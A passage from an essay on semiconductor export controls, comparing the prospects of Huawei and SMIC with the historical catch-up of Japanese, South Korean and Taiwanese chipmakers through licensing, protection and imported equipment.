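| Taking a chip apart | Architecture, interfaces to memory, packaging, often who made the parts | Manufacturing recipes, yields, designs that failed | A handful |
| Writing software for it | Programming interfaces, which operations slow AI models down | How the hardware team made its choices | Moderate numbers |
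| Hiring a foreign designer's engineers | Design methods, known mistakes | Foundry recipes, unless the engineers worked at a foundry | None |
| Designing chips on imported compute | More results about its own designs | Anything about the foreign chip | Moderate numbers |
| Selling to AI companies that grew on imports | What experienced customers need | How to build it | Large numbers |

Taking a chip apart is the most obvious way to learn from it, and outsiders' teardowns of Huawei's accelerators have shown that it works. With the right microscopes, engineers can measure a transistor and trace how the dies connect to the memory. But they can't see the temperatures and chemical mixtures used to make the chip, or the order in which the foundry tried them. They also can't work out the yield, because only working chips are sold.

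Chip designers can learn about as much from one H200 as from a million. Huawei's designers would therefore learn little more from sales large enough to hurt the company than from a few samples, and a ban would have to stop almost every chip to keep them from learning.

Writing software for foreign accelerators teaches AI developers which calculations dominate their models and how much time chips spend waiting for data. Much of that knowledge should carry over to another maker's chips, as skill in Pascal carried over to LISP. Familiarity with CUDA itself carries over less well, and the more of it developers have, the more they give up by switching. AI companies hold this knowledge at first, so Huawei gets it only by hiring their developers or by working with them, as it did when DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Ascend.

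Hiring people from a foreign chip maker can bring in knowledge that its products don't contain. The founder of Moore Threads, a Chinese accelerator designer, used to run Nvidia's business in China. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can gain absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge, just by hiring, because new technical staff take a long time to become useful and need competent colleagues who know the company. Huawei has such colleagues, but a start-up may not. Imports help only indirectly, because a foreign company with large local sales is more likely to employ local engineers. A ban might even help domestic makers for a while if the foreign company lays off those engineers and they can hire them.

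Imported compute can speed up chip design, as Culpium argued in the case of Nvidia's lithography software. In the 1989 model, this makes the company's own research more productive but doesn't increase what it can absorb from rivals. Engineers also need measurements from SMIC's machines to simulate how those machines will print a pattern. A chip designer can get the computing power without imports by renting it abroad.

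AI companies that start out using Nvidia chips may later buy Huawei's, and their experience makes them good judges of Huawei's chips. DeepSeek, for example, compared the Ascend 910C with the H100, which only a customer experienced with both could do. That comparison gives Huawei's engineers something like the clear performance gap that Kim thought a good crisis needed. But a customer that can buy all the H100s it wants has little reason to spend time testing Ascend chips. This feedback is therefore most useful when AI companies can import enough Nvidia chips to gain experience with them, but too few to meet their needs.

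### Learning against lost revenue

The numbers in the first example apply to design knowledge, some of which engineers can learn by studying a finished chip. Manufacturing knowledge is far harder to learn this way. If d is 2,000 for manufacturing instead of 20, the company doing 20 units of research gains only 0.5 units from the import.

That makes a large difference to how much research a company can cut before imports leave it worse off. Without imports, the company's knowledge is 20. For design, imports leave it better off unless lost revenue forces it to cut its research by almost two-thirds, from 20 to about 7. For manufacturing, a 2.4% cut is enough to leave it worse off. These numbers are invented, but imports seem much more likely to help Huawei's chip designers than SMIC's process engineers, who may lose orders and learn almost nothing in return.

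### A lost teacher or a useful crisis

If a ban cut the company off from all foreign design knowledge, its total would fall from 45 to 20, and it would have to raise its research from 20 to 45 to make up the loss. If half of the foreign knowledge still reached it, raising research to 30 would be enough. Chinese designers probably still get much more than half of that knowledge. They have the accelerators they bought before the controls, they can read what Nvidia publishes, and some Chinese companies still rent Nvidia chips abroad. So the controls could have accelerated Huawei, as Huang claims, without an implausible increase in its research.

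Losing access to Nvidia's chips could raise or lower Huawei's research effort. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, each unit of research yields less when there is less foreign knowledge to absorb. But without competition from Nvidia, Huawei can sell each improved chip to more buyers at a higher price. Either effect could be larger in theory. I expect the market effect to be larger while chips are scarce, but Cohen and Levinthal's work doesn't establish that.

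Kim's argument fits export controls awkwardly, though it often appeals to people who think controls backfire. An American export ban is a crisis imposed from outside, which Kim thought less effective than a constructed one. Beijing's refusal to let in H200s is closer to a constructed crisis, although officials imposed it, whereas Hyundai's own managers created its crises. Hyundai also kept acquiring foreign technology throughout, so its crises increased effort without reducing its access to foreign knowledge. China comes closest to Hyundai's position when it keeps out most foreign accelerators but lets its companies study some of them. Several large internet companies have received enough H200s for such study.

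SMIC is in a worse position, because its most useful outside sources of knowledge are the companies that sell it machines. Cohen and Levinthal ranked equipment suppliers above materials suppliers, government laboratories and universities for how closely their knowledge fits a firm's needs, and a closer fit makes knowledge easier to absorb. Controls on chipmaking equipment cut off that source. SMIC can work harder, but it has to learn by trial and error some of what a supplier's engineers could have told it.

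## Japan: a protected market and licensed technology

Japan kept foreign chips out of its market while licensing the technology to make them, so both sides of the argument about imports can cite it. Japanese companies' share of the world chip market rose from 20% in 1970 to 46% in 1991, while the American share fell from 60% to 39%, according to the National Research Council's *U.S.-Japan Strategic Alliances in the Semiconductor Industry* (1992). During this rise, Japanese companies had a protected home market, American technology and unusually demanding customers. The importance of each changed as the industry grew.

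### Licences and the price of entry

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. The young Japanese company that became Sony paid AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric, $25,000 to license the patents, according to EBSCO's *Morita Licenses Transistor Technology*. The licence let Sony make transistors, but its engineers had to work out for themselves how to make ones good enough for a radio. Japanese companies began producing transistors in 1953, and Sony's first transistor radio went on sale in August 1955, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.

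These companies needed government permission to spend foreign currency on a licence, which let the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) press for lower fees. Until the mid-1970s, the government also limited chip imports through quotas and prior-approval rules and almost prohibited foreign investment (Irwin, 1996, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*). To earn much in Japan, an American chip maker had to license its technology to Japanese rivals or share ownership with a Japanese partner.

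Motorola opened a sales office in Japan in 1962, found that it could sell little from there, and formed a joint venture with the component maker Alps Electric, according to the National Academies' *Case Studies of U.S.-Japan Technology Linkages in Semiconductors*. Foreigners could own no more than half of such a venture. This one only assembled, tested and sold chips, and it collapsed in the recession of 1974–75.

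Texas Instruments (TI) had more leverage because it owned basic patents on the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. In 1964 it asked to build its own factory in Japan, and it refused to license the patents while the government delayed. Under a 1968 settlement, TI could manufacture through a joint venture with Sony, each owning half. In return, it licensed the leading Japanese makers and agreed to limit its market share at first. TI bought out Sony a few years later. By the end of the 1960s, Japanese makers were paying American patent holders roughly a tenth of their revenue from integrated circuits.

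At this stage, licences helped Japan's chip industry more than quotas did, because there was nothing to protect until Japan had bought the patents. Western Electric sold licences to companies whether or not their home markets were protected. Quotas did affect the licensing terms. If TI could have shipped chips freely to Japan or owned a factory there outright, it would have had less reason to license its strongest Japanese rivals.

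The government also delayed royalty payments, though the delay later cost Japanese chipmakers money. TI's main integrated-circuit patent took effect in Japan only in 1989, when the Japanese market was worth over $15 billion a year. The patent ran until November 2001, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported analysts' estimates that it could bring TI hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### Calculators, watches and imported chips

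Japanese chip makers got much of their early volume from calculators and watches. In 1974 each was producing one to two million chips a month for such products, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Calculator makers wanted chips that used little power, to extend battery life, which led the Japanese industry to a type of circuit called CMOS. American makers mostly used another type, NMOS. Japanese makers therefore had years of practice with CMOS before the later switch to it, and Irwin lists American makers' unreadiness for that switch among the reasons they lost the memory market.

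Those customers also bought American chips. Intel developed the first microprocessor, the 4004, with technical help from Busicom, a Japanese calculator company that wanted it for its own machines. In the early 1970s Japanese electronics companies also imported digital chips from the United States, including advanced computer chips that no Japanese factory could yet supply. The quotas therefore protected the chips that Japan could make while letting its computer makers import the ones it couldn't. The government let imports fill roughly the gap between demand and domestic capacity (D − K in the formula for domestic sales), so they took few sales from Japanese chipmakers.

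By the mid-1970s Japanese electronics companies were switching to domestic chips, and imports from American makers fell sharply. The Japanese government then opened the market under American pressure, in 1974 according to the museum and in 1975 according to Irwin. Few formal barriers remained, yet the American share of the Japanese market hardly changed.

American chip companies blamed informal protection, but Irwin points to the structure of the industry, in which the ten largest companies made 80% of Japan's chips and bought half of all the chips sold there. NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba used their own chips in their own products and traded others among themselves under long-term arrangements. After Motorola returned to manufacturing in Japan around 1980, its staff found that some customers let it do the engineering work of fitting a chip to a product, then bought the chip from a Japanese company.

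Irwin quotes the political scientist Daniel Okimoto, who thought these relationships worked like import barriers, "only more effectively", because Japanese makers still had to compete hard with each other. In Baldwin and Krugman's simulation, no Japanese company enters the market for 16K memory chips without protection. But the simulation starts in 1978, after the quotas had ended, so the trade barrier they had to assume mostly represents what was left once formal protection was gone, and may have come more from buyers' habits than from policy.

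### The VLSI project, 1976 to 1980

In the mid-1970s Japanese computer makers heard that IBM was planning machines built on very large-scale integration (VLSI) chips, which would hold far more transistors than earlier ones. Politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed a joint laboratory to catch up. According to *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara 1983), all the computer makers opposed the idea at first, and MITI doubted that it would work. The companies that joined did so because they wanted the subsidies, and they spent about half a year arguing over where to put the laboratory.

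The members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. Sakakibara puts the budget at 70 billion yen, about $288 million, of which the state supplied 43% as interest-free loans. METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, gives almost the same figures. Another National Academies volume puts the state's share at 60%, but the lower figure is probably closer, since METI and Sakakibara agree and Sakakibara worked from the project's own records.

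About 100 researchers, most on loan from the five companies, worked in the joint laboratory on problems the companies had in common, such as drawing finer patterns with electron beams, measuring how carbon and oxygen affect silicon, and testing finished chips. The companies did the applied work in two separate groups. Sharing research on equipment and processes made cooperation easier because no company had to show a competitor its product designs. About fifty outside companies, including Canon and Olympus, helped by building experimental machines. Nikon, another camera maker, built a prototype of the machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon and began selling such machines in 1980.

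During the project, Japan built up its own toolmakers while relying on their foreign competitors for the best tools. Sakakibara cites an estimate that between a quarter and a third of the project's money went to American suppliers of the most advanced manufacturing and test equipment. Over the same period, foreign machines fell from 70–80% of Japan's equipment purchases to about 50%.

State support for Japan's chip industry was small relative to the companies' total sales but large relative to their chip research. Irwin calls it "modest at best", and METI estimates that subsidies to the five companies between 1973 and 1984 were at most 0.3–0.5% of their sales, against 1.3–4.1% for Chinese chip companies from 2009 to 2017. But Hitachi and Toshiba also sold power stations and refrigerators, so a share of total sales understates the support for chips. Sakakibara reports that the project's annual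 spending was two to three times what the five companies could have spent on chip research by themselves. That implies they could have spent about 6 to 9 billion yen a year, while the state loans alone came to 7.5 billion a year.

The project's effect on sales is harder to find. METI links the project to the rise in Japan's world market share from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. But Japanese companies introduced 64K memory chips in 1978, halfway through the project, and had taken 40% of the market for 16K chips by 1979, so the research came too late to explain much of either. It is a more plausible cause of their success with 256K chips from 1982 and of the growth of Japanese toolmakers.

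### How Japan won the memory market

American companies cut their investment in the recession of 1974–75, so they couldn't meet demand when it surged in 1977, and new Japanese suppliers filled the orders. The same thing happened in the recession of 1981–82. Japanese companies kept investing through the slump and moved early to 64K chips, and by the end of 1981 they had 70% of that market. They later took more than 80% of the market for 256K chips. Their share of worldwide DRAM sales rose from under 30% in 1978 to 75% in 1986.

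Between 1978 and 1985, Japanese chip makers spent about 28% of their sales on factories and equipment, compared with 16% for American ones. Irwin thinks the Japanese companies' ties to large banks may have been their most decisive advantage, because they could keep borrowing and investing while they lost money. Tech Monitor reports that Japanese memory makers lost $4 billion in 1985–86, twice as much as the Americans, yet Intel, Mostek and Motorola left the market.

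Quality also helped Japanese chipmakers. In 1981 a Hewlett-Packard representative presented evidence that the company had found far fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones. Japanese makers had learned to satisfy customers that Motorola considered the most demanding in the world. Memory chips from different makers are almost interchangeable, so American computer companies that cared about defects could switch suppliers quickly.

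The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade group, argued in 1983 that protection also drove the investment. It said Japanese companies were willing to build factories in a slump because they could count on sales at home, and that the resulting volume lowered their costs. This is the converse of the crowding-out argument, and it is compatible with Irwin's explanation because a bank is more willing to finance a factory whose output has likely buyers. The surviving evidence can't separate the two effects, since the same big companies had both bank backing and captive customers.

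### The 1986 agreement

By 1985 almost every American company that sold memory chips to others was leaving the memory business. Micron, a small maker in Idaho, complained to the US government that Japanese companies were selling below cost, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) complained about access to the Japanese market. The US and Japanese governments reached an agreement on 30 July 1986, just before final rulings were due in two of the dumping cases.

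The agreement set price floors to stop sales below cost. Each Japanese exporter reported its production costs, and the US Commerce Department used them to set a minimum American price for that company every quarter. The first floors relied on old data, and by late September the price of a 256K chip in the United States had almost doubled. Chips stayed cheap in other countries, so traders bought them in Asia and smuggled them in through Canada and Mexico. In April 1987 President Reagan, judging that Japan wasn't complying, imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. MITI had already told Japanese chip makers to cut output by 10%.

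In *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, Baldwin (1994) argues that the price floors ignored the learning curve and so hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. Companies usually price a new chip according to the lower costs they expect later, which a floor based on current costs prevents. The floors also guaranteed high profits to memory makers, about 90% of them Japanese, while Japanese chip users could still buy cheaply at home. Irwin cites an estimate that Japanese companies earned $1.2 billion from one generation of memory chip in 1988, which they could spend on research and new factories. The United States had helped create a shortage that financed its competitors, including South Korean makers, although strong demand for computers also pushed prices up.

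The price floors helped TI and Micron, the two American companies still selling memory chips, but none of those that had left the market returned. In 1989 several American companies planned a joint memory maker called U.S. Memories. It collapsed in January 1990, partly because big chip buyers such as Apple and Sun Microsystems wouldn't commit to buying its output. Japanese memory makers had never had this problem because their parent companies were among the main buyers.

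In a secret side letter to the agreement, Japan's government recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. MITI surveyed companies' purchasing plans and pressed them to buy abroad. The foreign share rose from 8.5% in mid-1986 to 13.4% in early 1991 and 20.2% in late 1992.

This was the closest Japan came to being forced to open its market, and it seems to have done its chip makers little harm at first. Their share of the world market fell from 52% in 1988, by METI's count, to 46% in 1991, by the National Research Council's. But more than half of the rise in foreign sales in Japan came after early 1991, so imports can't explain most of the decline. The decline may also partly reflect different ways of counting.

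### Who deserves the credit

In the early 1980s, Michael Borrus, James Millstein and John Zysman credited Japan's success in chips mainly to control of the home market. In their account, the government kept American companies from selling or investing freely, so they sold technology instead, and the big Japanese companies kept most of the market to themselves even after the formal barriers had gone. Clyde Prestowitz, who dealt with the dispute as a Commerce Department official, agreed that the market's opening in 1975 was partly an illusion. Hart's *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute* (1987) cites several causes, including the VLSI project, consumer electronics and the state telephone company's preference for Japanese suppliers, which was an early form of state-guaranteed demand.

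Irwin, who worked for the White House Council of Economic Advisers during the dispute, found the case for protection weak. The SIA couldn't name a current government practice that kept American chips out, and the American market share in Japan was about the same as the Japanese share in the United States. In 1986 the US government spent ten times as much as Japan's on chip research, though mostly for defence. Scott Callon is similarly sceptical about MITI's research consortia in *Divided Sun* (1995). He describes companies that competed throughout and did most of the work in their own laboratories, and he judges the projects after VLSI to be failures. Sakakibara's patent figures suggest more cooperation than that, but still not much, with researchers from different companies sharing credit for 16% of the VLSI project's patent applications.

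The two sides disagree partly because their best evidence comes from different periods, and each can be right about its own. Irwin's best evidence comes from the 1980s, after the quotas had ended. Borrus, Millstein and Zysman's case is strongest before 1975, when the quotas steered orders for calculator chips to Japanese factories and pushed TI into licensing its rivals.

Microprocessors are a better test of whether protection caused Japan's success, because the same government had protected the same companies. In the late 1970s Intel, Zilog and Motorola dominated high-end processors, while Japanese makers did well with simple 4-bit controllers for home appliances. If protection had been the main cause, Japan should have succeeded in both. Instead, it succeeded where its domestic customers were strong and careful mass production mattered more than design.

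### From memory chips to accelerators

Japanese companies could buy the world's best chipmaking equipment, and sellers were eager for their orders. In 1985 an official of the American equipment makers' association said that only Japanese orders were keeping many of its members in business. Extra chip orders gave a Japanese company both the money and the reason to install better machines. Protecting Huawei's sales does less for SMIC than protecting NEC's sales did for NEC's factories, because China can't buy the most advanced machines.

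Beijing also can't repeat the bargain Japan made with TI. Nvidia might be willing to license some of its technology in exchange for access to the Chinese market, but the US government would have to allow it. Motorola and Toshiba made such a trade as late as 1986, agreeing that Toshiba would receive Motorola's microprocessor technology in stages as Motorola's sales in Japan grew. Without US permission, closing the Chinese market to Nvidia would protect domestic chipmakers but wouldn't get them its technology.

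Accelerators also resemble microprocessors more than memory chips, because buyers choose them partly for the software that runs on them. Toshiba got the technology it had bargained for but made little headway, because most personal computers used Intel's processors. Huawei has the same problem with Nvidia's CUDA software. This dependence on software weakens the comparison with Japan's success in memory, but it may strengthen the case for protection, since a closed market can push developers to write software for domestic chips. Japan hardly tested that effect. Its main attempt to set its own computer standard, the TRON project of the 1980s, lost its planned place in Japanese schools after the United States objected in 1989.

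## South Korea and Taiwan: bought technology and export markets

South Korea and Taiwan became leading chip producers without the large home market that Japanese companies had relied on. In the early 1980s the Korea Development Institute, a state research body, advised its government that a country could support a chip industry only if it had more than 100 million people, an income above $10,000 a head and enough demand to use over half of its own chips. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) points out that Japan was the only East Asian country that qualified. By 1993 Samsung was the world's largest memory maker, and TSMC had built a new kind of business manufacturing chips that other companies designed. Both countries bought foreign technology and exported most of their output, so they show which kinds of foreign access help a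 newcomer with a small home market.

### Assembly plants and imported chips

American companies such as Fairchild and Motorola began assembling chips in South Korea in the mid-1960s because wages were low. They brought in the materials and machines, had Korean workers package the chips, and exported the result. By 1969 these chips were worth $35 million, or 5.6% of South Korea's exports. But S. Ran Kim's *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry* (1996) finds that the American subsidiaries made 95% to 99% of the country's integrated circuits and bought almost nothing from Korean companies. As late as 1983, wafer processing, which forms circuits on the silicon, was only 4.3% of Korean chip production.

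Taiwan started in much the same way. Foreign companies such as Philips and TI ran most of its low-end production lines in the 1970s, according to a backgrounder by the Swedish institute ISDP (2025).

Korean electronics companies also imported finished chips for their radios and televisions. That taught them to use chips but not to design them. A manager at Goldstar, now LG, said of its imported parts, "we used them, we assembled them, but we never designed".

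Dependence on imports did give these companies a reason to start making chips. In the 1970s they had trouble getting regular supplies from Japan, and they suspected Japanese chip makers of withholding chips because those companies also made televisions. In 1974 Samsung bought Korea Semiconductor, a struggling joint venture that had made the country's first large-scale integrated chips, and in 1979 Goldstar set up a chip company. When Samsung moved into memory, it also gave late deliveries from Japan as one of its reasons. This supports Huang's claim that cutting off a buyer encourages it to build its own chips, although the Korean companies never lost access completely and kept importing throughout.

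### Samsung buys its way into memory

Lee Byung-chul, Samsung's founder, decided in February 1983 to invest heavily in DRAM. One senior economic official privately predicted it would be Lee's first business failure. Samsung chose DRAM because the market was large and Japanese newcomers had already broken into it. The chips were also simpler to design than processors, so a company that was good at manufacturing could compete.

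According to SEAJ Journal (2014), a Japanese trade journal, Samsung bought the mask designs for 64K and 256K memory from Micron, an American company. Masks are the stencils a factory uses to print circuits. Samsung also bought CMOS process technology and the production method for a 16K memory chip from Sharp, a Japanese electronics company. Lee thought that if Samsung spent time and money on its own basic research, it would only fall further behind.

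Samsung also set up a company in Silicon Valley, later called Tristar Semiconductor, because it couldn't find enough qualified engineers in South Korea. Engineers there developed chips and sent the designs to South Korea for mass production, where a second group worked on absorbing and improving the imported technology. When yields were low, Samsung put planners, researchers, engineers and production workers into one team to find the cause. It built its first memory factory in six months instead of the usual two or three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*.

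Samsung, which had been making simpler chips since 1974, had a working 64K chip in November 1983 and was exporting it to the United States by the autumn of 1984.

### Hyundai and Goldstar

Hyundai entered the industry in the same year with a similar plan, and the comparison shows how much the value of a licence depends on the buyer. Hyundai was new to electronics. Its Silicon Valley subsidiary designed SRAM, a different kind of memory, to avoid competing with the Japanese, but design faults kept yields poor until the end of 1985. Hyundai then licensed designs from Vitelic, a small American company, but fewer than 30% of the 256K chips it made from them worked. It sold the Silicon Valley laboratory to Siemens in 1986.

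Hyundai gained more from a foreign customer than from its technology licences. From 1986 to 1991 it made 256K memory chips for Texas Instruments, which supplied the design and sold the chips under its own name. S. Ran Kim credits this work with teaching Hyundai how to manufacture that generation of memory. By 1988 Hyundai had the best yields of any Korean maker and had made its first profit.

Goldstar tried to rely on the home market. It made a mix of logic chips and simple microprocessors, mainly for its own products, and sold memory chips only as a sideline. In 1984 it had a chance to supply the American company LSI Logic, which cancelled the contract because Goldstar's chips weren't good enough. Goldstar switched to memory in 1989, after watching Samsung succeed, and licensed the technology from Hitachi, for which it already made products. Guaranteed customers within its own group didn't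 make Goldstar competitive, but its experience doesn't prove that selling at home holds a company back, because logic chips are harder to design than memory.

### Surviving the price collapse

The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in mid-1984, just before Samsung entered the market, to about 30 cents a year later. American demand for personal computers had slumped, and Japanese makers were cutting prices aggressively. Some accused them of selling at a loss to drive out the Koreans.

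Samsung had lost about 200 billion won, or $250 million, on chips by the end of 1986. In 1984 and 1985 it invested three times as much in chips as it earned from them. Samsung was a chaebol, one of the family-controlled groups that dominate South Korean industry, and its head office could move money between member companies. Profits from telecommunications and consumer electronics paid for the chip factories. Hyundai's chairman had planned for five years of losses from the start.

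The 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan then limited Japanese output and set minimum prices. By late 1987 buyers were short of 256K chips, and Samsung recovered the previous five years' investment in a single year. American computer companies also wanted another supplier because most American memory makers had left the market. S. Ran Kim cites an account in which Samsung's finances had become very risky just before the recovery, so the timing was lucky.

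This is the closest historical case to the White House option of flooding China with American accelerators to overwhelm Huawei. Japanese makers had more experience than Samsung and a much larger market share, and the price fell by 90%, yet Samsung stayed in the market. Huawei also has other businesses that can fund its chips and a government that wants it to succeed. I think a flood of H200s would be more dangerous to the smaller Chinese accelerator companies, which have no phone or telecommunications business to support them.

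The collapse also happened on the world market. Closing South Korea to Japanese memory would have done little for Samsung, because it had to match the world price to sell in the United States.

### The gap, generation by generation

Samsung's lag behind the leading makers shrank with almost every generation of memory. Chin Dae-je, a manager in Samsung's memory division, put the gap at about five years for the 64K chip, two years for the 1M and six months for the 4M (The Moscow Times, *Samsung Unveils New Chip*, 1994). Other sources give slightly different figures. The Asia Business Daily puts the 64K gap at four years, and *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009), a short blog note from Innovation and Economic Analysis, gives two years for the 256K chip and one for the 1M. The state electronics institute ETRI puts the 4M gap at a year, but it dates the Korean chip to February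 1989, when a joint project ended, whereas S. Ran Kim dates it to February 1988.

| Memory generation | Samsung's first chip | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | November 1983 | 4 to 5 years |
| 256K | Late 1984 | About 2 years |
| 1M | July 1986 | 1 to 2 years |
| 4M | February 1988 | 6 months to 1 year |
| 16M | About 1990 | Slightly behind in samples, first in mass production (1991) |
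| 64M | August 1992 | Ahead |
| 256M | 1994 | Ahead |

Most of these figures come from Samsung, and they show when a chip first worked, not when it sold. In 1994 Samsung was making neither the 64M nor the 256M commercially, because customers still wanted the 16M. Its sales still confirm the trend, since it became the largest DRAM maker in 1992. *韓国半導体産業の技術発展*, Yoshioka's study of Samsung's process technology, also finds that the company caught up at the 16M generation and led from the 64M.

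The Asia Business Daily says Samsung's 64K chip cut the technology gap from ten years to four. If that is right, Samsung made up six years in about nine months, mostly by buying technology. Closing the remaining four years took until the early 1990s, and by then Samsung was doing most of the development itself.

Lee and Lim (2001), in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, compared how several Korean industries caught up. They described the memory makers as skipping stages, because they started with the 64K chip and never made the three generations from 1K to 16K. This fits Irwin and Klenow's finding that experience with one generation of memory usually didn't help with the next, so Samsung could join late without missing much useful experience.

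Shin objects that every late entrant has to skip something, and that Samsung skipped nothing when it took the lead. Samsung developed the 4M and 16M chips at almost the same time and made both in large numbers. Japanese companies had done the same with the 16K and 64K chips a decade earlier, after years of catching up with one generation only to find that the Americans had moved on to the next. Shin thinks Samsung could work on two generations at once because its designers worked beside its production lines and learned from them. That suggests experience does carry over from one generation to the next, at least within a company organised to use it. Shin's account fits how Samsung overtook Japan, though Lee and Lim's still fits how it entered the industry.

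Samsung also spent far more than its competitors. Between 1987 and 1992 it put 40% of its chip revenue into factories and equipment, compared with an industry average of about 20%. From 1988 to 1991 it invested $396 million a year in DRAM, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the biggest Japanese investor. It moved early from six-inch to eight-inch wafers. By Samsung's figures, the new lines cost 1.4 times as much as the old ones and produced 1.8 times as many chips, so each chip needed 22% less investment. Equipment makers were in a slump and gave Samsung discounts, which raised the saving to about a third.

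### Foreign machines

Korean chip makers didn't try to build their own tools the way Japan had. In 1989 they imported 97% of their equipment and 90% of their materials, and in 1994 they still imported 91% of their equipment. This left them exposed to their suppliers, as they found when Japan restricted sales of some chipmaking chemicals in 2019. But it also let them buy the best machines from any country. A researcher at Hyundai's institute told S. Ran Kim that this was why Hyundai had better yields than Japanese makers, who tended to keep using their own suppliers' machines.

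The economist Hattori had argued that Korean companies grew quickly because imported automated machines replaced skills they didn't have. Yoshioka accepts this explanation for the catch-up years, but it can't explain how Samsung later stayed ahead, because a company that is first to a new generation of chips has to develop manufacturing methods it can't buy.

SMIC can't follow the same path because it can't buy the most advanced machines. A Chinese factory that could buy any machine might advance a long way before it needed leading process research of its own. SMIC needs that research much earlier, while it is still behind.

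### What the South Korean government paid for

The state did little for the chip makers when they entered the market. Its 1975 plan to replace imported electronic components with domestic ones had little effect. In the early 1980s, after a costly drive into heavy industry in the 1970s, the government was trying to control inflation and avoid large new investments. It also feared American complaints about unfair trade, and officials persuaded Samsung to delay announcing its 256K chip by a year.

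Earlier policy helped indirectly. In the 1970s the South Korean government controlled the banks and lent to favoured companies at interest rates below inflation, on condition that they exported. Most of the loans went to steel, ships and chemicals, but the lending made the chaebol big enough to carry years of losses on chips. South Korea also protected its television makers from imports, and its consumers paid higher prices for poorer sets. Some of the profits that financed Samsung's factories therefore probably came from a protected market, though not one for chips.

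The government began direct support in 1986, after Samsung's 256K chip had shown that the business could work. The government and the state telephone company put about $50 million into a project to develop the 4M chip, and the companies put in about $47 million. The state's contribution was spread over more than two years and three companies. Soon afterwards, Samsung alone was investing about eight times that total in DRAM each year.

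Officials wanted a joint laboratory like Japan's VLSI project, but the companies distrusted each other and each did its own research. They still learned from one another through progress reviews, because the committee that reviewed the work of Samsung, the leader, included people from Hyundai and Goldstar. Samsung would have developed the chip anyway, though the project probably saved it time. By the 1990s the companies considered later projects like it nearly useless and stayed in them to keep on good terms with the government.

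### Taiwan buys a complete process

Taiwan's government bought the technology and learned to use it before the country had any company to sell it to. The government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973. According to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, ITRI's founder, the economics minister Y.S. Sun, planned the chip programme with Pan Wen-yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA. Chinese engineers working in the United States advised them on which technology to buy.

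These advisers wanted ITRI to acquire the full ability to make chips, with a factory that could produce them for sale worldwide. According to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024), some officials and Chinese-American engineers objected that the government should create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing to others. Business Next, a Taiwanese technology magazine, reports that the planners had also studied why earlier technology transfers failed, and blamed too little research spending, untrained staff and a lack of support after the transfer.

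On 5 March 1976 ITRI signed a ten-year licence with RCA that covered design, mask making, wafer processing, packaging, testing and production management. From May that year ITRI sent 35 to 40 people to RCA for six to twelve months. Robert Tsao, who joined ITRI in its early days and later led the chip maker UMC, recalled in an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2012) that the group went to learn "this entire technology".

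An outdated process can still teach a company how to run a factory. The smallest features in RCA's process were 7.5 microns across, when leading American factories were at 3 microns, but the process was reliable and the engineers could practise every step on it. ITRI's demonstration factory opened in 1977 and got better yields than RCA's own plants in the United States, according to the encyclopaedia article *Semiconductor industry in Taiwan*.

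In *Technology Leverage as Latecomer Strategy*, a chapter of their book *Tiger Technology* (2000), Mathews and Cho argue that East Asian latecomers built high-technology industries through "leverage", meaning that they took technology from the leaders and built on it instead of inventing their own. This is their explanation for how these countries built such industries while seeming to spend very little on research. They describe ITRI as perhaps the most capable institution in the world at finding useful foreign technology, importing it and adapting it for local companies.

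Taiwan's experience qualifies Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a company must do research to learn from others. Taiwanese companies spent little on research, but ITRI had learned the technology with public money, and its staff moved into the companies. The method worked less well in biotechnology, which Taiwan made a priority in 1982 on the advice of a different group, led by American chip executives. Thirty years later the results were still modest.

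### UMC and TSMC

ITRI turned the demonstration factory into a company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), in 1980. Public and private investors shared the cost. UMC made older chips for low-power electronics, a market where it didn't have to match the leading American and Japanese factories.

ITRI then started a programme to develop more advanced chips. Its president, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at TI and doubted that Taiwan could design advanced chips that would sell abroad. He thought Taiwan's strength was manufacturing, and in 1987 the programme became TSMC, a company that would make only chips designed by other companies. According to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*, the Dutch company Philips put in capital and its existing process technology, while ITRI supplied the workforce.

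Philips was a shareholder, licensor and customer of TSMC, and it also supplied TSMC's first chief executive, James Dykes, according to the industry website SemiWiki. Because Philips needed good chips from TSMC and owned part of its profits, it had more reason to teach TSMC well than a company that only sold a licence and was paid whether or not the buyer's factory worked.

Imports also affect a foundry differently from a company that sells its own chips, because the foundry may have made the imported chips. TSMC lost nothing when a Taiwanese computer maker chose an American chip over a local one, as long as TSMC had made the American chip. Foreign designers could give TSMC their designs without worrying that it would sell a rival product. Its customers were companies that might otherwise have been its competitors, so growing imports into Taiwan could even mean more work for it.

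### Engineers who moved

Both countries also gained from engineers who had worked for American companies. Taiwan Today reports that Chintay Shih had a doctorate from Princeton and had worked at a computer company in San Diego before he joined ITRI, days before it signed the RCA licence. He later became its president. At TSMC, Chang hired former colleagues from TI as managers.

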